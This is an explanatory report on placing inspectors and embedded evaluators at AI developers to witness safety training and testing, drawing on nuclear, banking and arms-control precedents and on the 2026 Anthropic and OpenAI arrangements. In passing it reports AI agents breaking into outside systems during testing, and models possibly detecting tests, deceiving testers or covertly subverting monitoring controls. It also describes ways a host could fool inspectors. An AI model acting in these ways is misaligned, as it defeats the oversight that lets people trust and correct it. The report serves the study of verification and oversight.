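# Resident inspectors and third-party witnessing of AI training and pre-deployment testing

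## What it would mean to witness AI safety training and testing

To witness a procedure is to watch someone carry it out, in person or by live link, so as to testify afterwards that they did. Inspectors already do this in arms control and in heavy industry. In AI, one state would place inspectors at another state's AI developer to check that the developer put its most advanced models through safety training and tests that both states had agreed on. The state that sends the inspectors and relies on their report is the inspecting party, and the state or developer whose facility they enter is the host. An inspector who stays at the site for months or years is a resident inspector.

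States might want this kind of witnessing because training leaves little trace outside the building. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that spying from a distance is of limited use for this reason, and that the state under scrutiny has to help demonstrate its own compliance.

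### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The computation used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The result of pre-training is a base model, which can continue a chemistry textbook or a forum quarrel equally well but does not consistently follow or decline instructions.

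Those habits come from post-training. Developers usually begin by training the model on written examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or a program that checks whether code runs. Most safety training also happens in post-training. It can use examples of the model refusing to help with a weapon, or reinforcement learning in which the grader scores answers against written rules. Post-training largely determines which requests the model will comply with, although some safety work happens elsewhere, such as filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data or putting a separate filter in front of the finished model.

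An inspector witnessing safety training faces two difficulties. First, developers can mix safety material with other training material, so that a single run teaches both coding and refusals. A separate "safety stage" may not exist until an agreement defines one. Second, a short further round of training, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training, can weaken or remove the effects of safety training.

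During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Developers run their pre-deployment tests on these checkpoints to measure what the model can do (find software vulnerabilities, for instance), how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. The developer picks a checkpoint to release, often compresses it so that it costs less to run, connects it to tools and deploys it. The developer later updates the model, sometimes under the same product name, and many updates involve more post-training.

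However, models act before they are released. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that all of these incidents happened before the agents reached customers. An agreement that took effect only at release would not have covered them.

### Two states and one developer

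Suppose states A and B agree that any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation must go through a safety post-training stage, with agreed data and an agreed method, and then an agreed set of tests, before anyone uses it. Both states have this duty, but it is enough to consider B's inspectors at A's developer. They are there to find out whether the model the developer is now using went through the agreed stage and tests, not whether that stage makes a model safer.

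The example is close to what people who work on verification already discuss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical treaty that caps the computation in a training run or requires particular training data or algorithms. It estimates that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps in which such caps are counted. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of a US-China agreement under which each side must declare any run above a threshold in advance and submit it to monitoring. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, says it would like to make it possible to check that training follows agreed code and data, and that the model running on a given set of chips is one that passed certain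 tests. Together, those two checks would cover nearly all of the agreement between A and B.

The threshold is a weak point because it fits pre-training, where computation has traditionally been concentrated, while the duties in the example apply to post-training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) base their proposals on pre-training thresholds but concede that states may later have to look at post-training, or at the everyday running of models, instead.

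### What a witness can truthfully say

Suppose B's inspector watched the whole safety stage. Afterward, the inspector can testify that the staff started the program they had declared, that it ran on the data they identified, and that it finished. This testimony is only as good as the inspector's view of what happened, and it doesn't cover whether the training achieved anything.

An auditor who arrives a month after the agreed stage works from logs, settings files and interviews, and can say that the records are consistent with the stage having taken place. They would also be consistent if someone had falsified them to fit. Much of what the literature calls inspection is auditing of this kind. The "AI developer inspections" that Wasil and colleagues propose consist of interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and perhaps a review of code, none of which requires anyone to be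 present while the model trains.

B could also run its own tests, which would show how the model supplied by the developer answered on that day. This is better evidence of the model's behaviour than watching someone else's test, because B chooses the questions. But it reveals little about how the model came to behave that way. A good score might result from the agreed safety stage, from other training, or from the model detecting that it is being tested. B also cannot determine how the model was trained by inspecting its weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers existing techniques for studying a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

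Certification is a judgement that a product meets a requirement. In the EU, private organisations that member states designate as notified bodies make this judgement for many kinds of goods. The certifier relies on evidence that may include witnessed tests, but it need not have witnessed anything itself.

Machines can also produce evidence. A chip with the right security features can sign a statement that a particular program ran on particular data. The signature shows that the program ran, unless someone compromised the key or tampered with the hardware. A cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of a file recorded now, can later show whether the file has changed. Scher and Thiergart would use such features to establish that the model being tested is the one in service. The model would run in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and the tested weights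 would have to match those in service. They doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

That uncertainty is much of the reason to send people. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, treats oversight, technical proof and trusted infrastructure as complementary. Witnessing would presumably count as oversight.

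The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compliance with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols among the things that parties can verify now or in the near future. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Much of the disagreement probably comes from assuming different adversaries. The Board says that human-led audits require "some access and trust", while Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, with militaries using AI for secret purposes and developers spreading training across many small sites. A and B are rivals, so the harsher assumptions seem to fit them better.

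### Six premises

Six things must be true for B to conclude from its inspector's report that the model in use went through the agreed stage and tests.

1. The inspector sees the real process. Most of what anyone sees of a training run is numbers on a screen. If the numbers come from a decoy run, a compliant run staged for the inspector while the developer makes the actual model elsewhere, the testimony is honest and worthless.
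2. The inspector is there at the decisive moments. Suppose the safety stage ends on Friday with the inspector watching, and on Sunday night an engineer trains the model further and undoes it. An agreement can oblige the developer to wait for the inspector at chosen steps, which industrial inspectors call hold points, but somebody has to choose the right steps.
3. The inspector watches the model that the developer later uses. A developer could put one checkpoint through everything and then serve a different one under the same name.
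4. The host admits the inspector and allows the work. It could refuse a visa, or close a room to protect trade secrets on the one day that mattered.
5. The inspector is competent and independent. Someone who can't read the settings of a training run will miss a learning rate (the setting that governs how far each step moves the weights) so low that the safety stage changes almost nothing. Someone who hopes for a job at the developer may notice and keep quiet.
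6. The inspector can report what they found. If A's developer may strike out whatever it calls confidential, B may never learn about the engineer on Sunday night.

B needs all six. If any one fails, B can no longer tell from the report whether A cheated. Some failures are much easier to notice than others. B will know about a refused visa, but a successful decoy run produces the same reassuring report as an honest one.

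Requiring all six premises to hold is demanding. If B thought each premise was 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 98% each, it would be about 89%. These numbers are only illustrative, and independence is a generous assumption when the host may be hostile, because a developer that means to cheat will target the weakest premise. Strong safeguards for the other five won't help much in that case.

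B also cares whether anyone altered the model after the safety stage. A person can watch the safety stage take place, but the claim that nobody altered the model afterwards covers everything that has happened since. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims like this one among the basic problems of AI verification.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The agreement between A and B has no real counterpart yet. As far as is publicly known, no state or international body had inspectors at a foreign AI developer in early December 2026, and none of the main arrangements announced that year provides for them. The closest equivalent is the small number of outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 by agreement with the companies.

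Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the United States and China had just held a first AI dialogue. Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides would establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

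Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Of everything under discussion, this came closest to the example, since two states can hardly check each other's tests before they have discussed what testing involves. After returning from the meeting in Shenzhen, Donald Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

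Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a working incident channel.

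Observers expect little more for now. In The Straits Times before the November meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. They may be right, but the politics can change, as they did when Trump announced the guardrails after long opposing AI regulation.

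Other governments have asked for more. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). States signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, and it had 38 signatories by late November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists the organization's tasks as technology exchange, coordination of national strategies and joint projects, but not inspection. The UN General Assembly has an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Who would enforce any rules is unsettled, according to Biometric Update.

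Domestic arrangements are further along. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on frontier development. American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have now promised a version of this audit in an accord with the Trump administration. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company would hire its own auditor, and the reported terms give foreign governments no role.

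## Kinds of inspector and what each was set up to do

Regulators and treaty bodies have put inspectors into other people's facilities for decades, and an inspectorate for A's developer will probably be modeled on one of their arrangements. These arrangements differ mainly in what their designers feared from the host. A careless host wants the same outcome as the inspector but makes mistakes. A self-interested host cuts corners when that saves money and a penalty looks unlikely. A hostile state can plan a deception and order its officials and companies to take part. B has to prepare for a hostile state, so if a scheme has worked against careless companies, that is only weak evidence that it would work for B.

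### Nuclear plants and banks

The best-known resident inspectors work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before the NRC had residents, its inspectors travelled from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. A two-year trial began in June 1974, with two inspectors living at or near the plants and covering four reactor sites between them. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned 20 residents in 1978. It placed residents faster after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had one, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts. The agency wanted to know the plants better, check staff and equipment for itself, and respond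 faster when something went wrong.

By December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. On a typical day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch a test or a repair, and check that the plant has fixed the faults it recorded earlier. They also talk to employees, who can bring them safety allegations. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. Their assessments go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

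Residents usually live in towns near the plant. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and limits them to seven years at one plant, up from five. In a 1997 staff paper, the NRC said the five-year limit helped keep inspectors objective, but it was already planning to try a seven-year limit, presumably because inspectors had to leave just as they got to know a plant well.

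Most of this makes sense only if the operator also wants to avoid an accident. A resident who finds a safety problem promptly reports it to NRC management and to the operator, who is expected to correct it. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, and a careless operator needs that help. The night visits and the allegations also guard against an operator acting in its own interest. But the NRC also licenses the plants and can order one to shut down, and B would have no such power over A's developer.

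Specialists from regional offices and headquarters support the residents by carrying out other inspections. In 2026, the NRC proposed cuts that would mostly reduce the specialists' time. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported a plan to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, which officials said would not affect the residents. Two generalists at an AI developer would need similar support from people who know, for example, how reinforcement learning code works.

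In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve also assign teams of resident examiners to the largest banks year-round. The examiners read loan files, risk models and board minutes, question managers, and judge whether the bank is sound and obeys the law. Supervisors expect banks to act in their own interest, since shareholders keep the gains from risky lending while deposit insurance may bear some of the losses. The law therefore entitles examiners to see the bank's books and makes it a crime to deceive them.

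In one respect, a bank is more like an AI developer than a reactor is, because bank examiners mostly inspect computer records. But an examiner can ask a borrower for a matching record of a loan, while few people outside an AI developer would have one for a training run.

### Notified bodies and the EU AI Act

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its product. For a medical device, the notified body reviews the design documents, audits the manufacturer's quality system and may test samples before it issues a certificate. The system long assumed that a manufacturer might be careless but would present its real product. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies for medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. New EU rules adopted the same year require unannounced audits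 at least once every five years for many devices, as a precaution against manufacturers' self-interest.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, notified bodies check some of the AI systems classed as high-risk because of their sensitive uses. They check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, developers assess their own systems.

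General-purpose AI models, the kind A's developer trains, come under a separate chapter that doesn't require a notified body to certify them before release. This is probably because product certification compares a product with technical standards for an intended purpose. A model that can write code, summarise contracts and explain chemistry has no single purpose, and no settled standards for such models existed when legislators wrote the Act. They placed duties directly on the developer instead. For the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, these duties include testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

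The European Commission enforces these duties itself. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, it could use its enforcement powers from August 2026.

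Those powers would let the Commission run its own tests on a finished model. The two articles don't provide for officials to be present while a developer trains or tests one. The powers also depend on the developer wanting to do business in the EU. B might have similar leverage if A's developer wanted customers in B, but it would have none over a model that A kept for its own government.

### Inspectors inside another state

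The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states, so its safeguards have to work even if a government lies. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by counting, weighing and sampling. They aim to detect in time whether the state has diverted enough material for a bomb, using 8 kg as the yardstick for plutonium. Most inspectors visit rather than being stationed at a site. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nothing relevant has changed. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

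This accounting works because removing plutonium leaves less behind. But a developer that copies a checkpoint still has the original, so an inspector who counts the files at the declared site will find nothing missing.

The closest precedent for A and B is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From July 1988, the Americans kept inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed city northeast of Moscow, and the Soviets kept inspectors outside an American one in Magna, Utah. Each side could station up to 30 people there around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gates, but they could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring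 Inspections*.

The negotiators chose Votkinsk because the Americans feared that banned SS-20 missiles might leave the plant in SS-25 canisters. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had closely similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The inspections were set up to detect the clearest difference, which was inside the canister, where the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long and the SS-20's was 2.87 metres.

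The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set the rules. Before any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile reached the gate, Soviet officials had to declare it. The Americans could weigh and measure every vehicle that left, but had to let through anything too small or too light. They could image the inside of a declared canister, and eight times a year they could look inside one. If a vehicle carried another covered object large enough to be a missile, the Soviets had to show that it wasn't one. The plant could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency.

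These are rules for a host that might be hostile. The American inspectors worked in pairs, and one of their commanders told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American team at this one factory eventually included 23 contractors, among them engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, and ten cargo flights brought furnishings and equipment in January 1989 alone. The X-ray machine that measured the second stage, which the United States considered essential, was not ready until January 1990, so the inspectors spent their first 18 months or so without their main instrument. The Soviet inspectors at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, began with a measuring tape and a rod.

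Portal monitoring suited missiles because they are large and have to leave the factory by road or rail. A model can leave a data centre over a network cable, and further training that removes its safety behaviour can leave the file size unchanged, so B's inspectors would have to be inside the data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal that assumes little trust between the United States and China, would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Neither superpower allowed inspectors that kind of access at its missile plant in 1988.

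Inspectors also witnessed procedures under the INF Treaty. When either side destroyed its missiles, the other side's inspectors checked the items against the declared list, watched each agreed step, and could tell their escorts if the crew departed from the procedure. Both sides then confirmed that the work was complete. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The treaty is the best argument from arms control that rivals can witness an agreed procedure. It is a weaker precedent for AI because a developer can undo safety training after the inspector leaves, which was not possible with a destroyed missile.

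### What the Uppsala data can support

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, maintain a database of arms control agreements. An analysis by the centre (2026) sorts 128 of them, signed between 1817 and 2021, into four levels of oversight. The highest is "verified compliance", which the analysis describes as checking by an independent body such as the IAEA. That description is too narrow, because states inspect each other in most of the mechanisms recorded at this level.

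Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, took 99 of these mechanisms from 31 agreements. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues also count 99 but attribute them to 33 treaties, and neither team explains the difference.) For each mechanism, *Who Watches?* records who inspects, whether the agreement is between two states or more than two, the purpose of the check, and whether inspectors get access to an area or to particular items. The inspector may come from another party to the treaty, from a body the treaty created, or from an existing outside body. The breakdown below groups the last two as "institutional".

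| Agreement | Mechanisms | States inspect each other | Institutional inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two states | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Among more than two | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |
| All | 99 | 78 (79%) | 21 (21%) |

A state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which they take as a sign that institutional credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. They recommend that near-term AI agreements start with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight", in which a government oversees a developer, while states prepare a long-term international inspectorate.

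The first half of that recommendation doesn't follow from the data, because all 99 mechanisms come from agreements between states and none shows how well a government oversees a company. The NRC's resident inspectors would be better evidence, but they aren't in the dataset. The second half has some support, but the coding covers what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether inspectors caught anyone. States may also not use a right to challenge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator.

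Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new multilateral organisation that would rely first on continuous monitoring, using sources such as power-grid and chip-export data, and would send inspectors to major facilities routinely or when something looked wrong. They note that institutions use remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate that states do when they inspect each other. They give no counts, and with only 21 institutional mechanisms, a single case could change the ratio substantially. For example, if 7 of the 21 and 3 of the other 78 used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7, and one more case among the 78 would reduce it to 6.5.

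The ratio also seems to leave out spy satellites, the main way rival states have watched each other from a distance. The same team reports that all 10 clauses forbidding interference with such surveillance are in treaties between two states. What an institution monitors also matters. The IAEA uses cameras to monitor declared nuclear sites, and the test-ban organisation uses 337 facilities to detect explosions. Power-grid data might show that a large training run was under way, but not whether it included the agreed safety stage.

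According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, both teams did this work in a two-day research sprint in April 2026. Their analysis is therefore preliminary, but their figures are a useful record of what states have accepted. When two states agreed to verification, they nearly always sent their own inspectors, who tended to get close access to particular items, while institutions got wider access to an area. B wants close access to one item, the model that A's developer is using, so on precedent alone it would send its own inspectors.

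## The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors, called embedded evaluators. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms of their access. No law or treaty required either company to admit any.

### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

AI companies had previously used outside testers mostly to measure what particular models could do and to find gaps in their safeguards. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, studied how AI companies use AI internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot on the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions.

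Demands for closer scrutiny grew after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to do this. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

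That phrase has no agreed meaning, and much of the later argument is about what it should mean. An employee can usually search internal documents, follow colleagues' discussions and ask someone on another team a question without needing permission. An evaluator with the same freedom might find something that nobody had thought to show them, or that somebody had hoped they wouldn't see. This is much less likely if the company hands over a prepared set of files.

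Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that the US government should back third-party evaluators who would investigate incidents and also stay inside the developers all year round. They would read internal chat and logs and ask executives for meetings. Leicht argued that many of the worst risks come from decisions a company makes long before release, such as how it sets up a training run, so someone who only tests finished models may arrive too late. B has the same reason to want people on site, because the agreed safety stage also happens before release.

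Leicht preferred independent organisations to government officials partly because safety staff already know and trust them. If officials joined a safety team's chat channel, he expected the channel to go quiet. Staff would presumably be even more guarded with B's inspectors, who would represent a rival government. He conceded that familiarity also makes evaluators less willing to confront their hosts. He thought this problem was worse while companies could choose whether to have evaluators, and hoped a government mandate would reduce it.

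### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. It would therefore show evaluators this information and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. An inspector at a developer in country A would do much the same job for country B, examining things that A would never hand to B's government.

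Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried. UA.News reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

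Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. Like those examiners, METR works inside the company it assesses and has similar access to information, but it relies on an agreement with that company rather than on legal authority.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture (the design of the network that the weights belong to) remain off limits. UA.News lists the same three as grounds for redaction. B probably doesn't need the architecture, because a cryptographic commitment can show that two files are identical without revealing their contents. Legal privilege is more worrying, because a developer could hide an awkward test result by having its lawyers commission the test and then claiming that the result was privileged. Nobody has accused Anthropic of doing this, but B would have to consider the possibility.

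METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. An evaluator in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Middle-tier evaluators would receive more information and could publish without approval, although Anthropic could still redact what they wrote. METR has similar publication rights to middle-tier evaluators but much greater access.

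Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. Two wary states might also like to start an evaluator on a small task and widen its access later. But the lowest tier's publication rule would be useless to state B from the start, because state A's developer could refuse to approve a report of a violation.

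### The dispute over publication

METR's publication rights followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that publishing the findings would reveal trade secrets. But the information a company most wants to protect may also be what readers need to judge a model's risks. For example, the details of a new training method could help a competitor and also explain why a model has started to deceive its testers.

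On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also committed to describing the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations.

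METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can remove from a report. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.

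For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

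Even so, after reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, METR published its view that the public version understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was then preparing for its initial public offering. METR's criticism is decent evidence that an evaluator can contradict a company that invited it in.

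Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also said that METR's work began well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it. The embedded team's terms allow fewer redactions, so its reports may be more complete.

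McCandlish's reason would matter even more to A, because B is the kind of competitor that A wouldn't want to help. But how much a host needs to hide depends on the question. METR noted in its report on February and March that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. What speeds up Anthropic's research is close to its most valuable secret. Whether a particular model went through an agreed safety stage is a much narrower question, and an inspector could answer yes without explaining how the developer trained the model. A "no" would be harder to handle, since B would want to see the evidence before it accused A of cheating.

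### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already admitted a few outsiders for short periods. In July and August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR described the work in October. The two were escorted, used company devices that had to stay on site, and produced a long private report and a short public one. Arms inspectors would be familiar with escorts and host-owned equipment, and A would probably insist on restrictions at least as strict.

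On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They would receive access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

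- that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls;
- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- that models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally;
- that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

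Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in his newsletter, thezvi.

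Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague restarted a training run over the weekend with one of the monitors switched off. If the story is mistaken or malicious, the attestation rule would keep it out of the report. If it is true and the logs confirm it, Apollo can still publish it. But if someone has deleted the logs, the engineer's word is the only evidence, and OpenAI can keep the story out by declining to attest to it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what. B might then have grounds to demand more access, but hardly enough evidence to prove a violation.

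METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from the monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is more limited than METR's October proposal for a broad survey, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

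Transluce, a research lab, will assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after post-training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal activity), will monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like technical help than inspection.

| Evaluator and host | Length | Scope | Access | Talking to staff | Publication |
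|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No end date reported | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | No terms reported | Anthropic must approve |
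| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, intervention and monitoring records | OpenAI selects staff; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports, after redaction; what staff say needs attestation or independent support |
| METR at OpenAI | No length reported | Misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records | No terms reported | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
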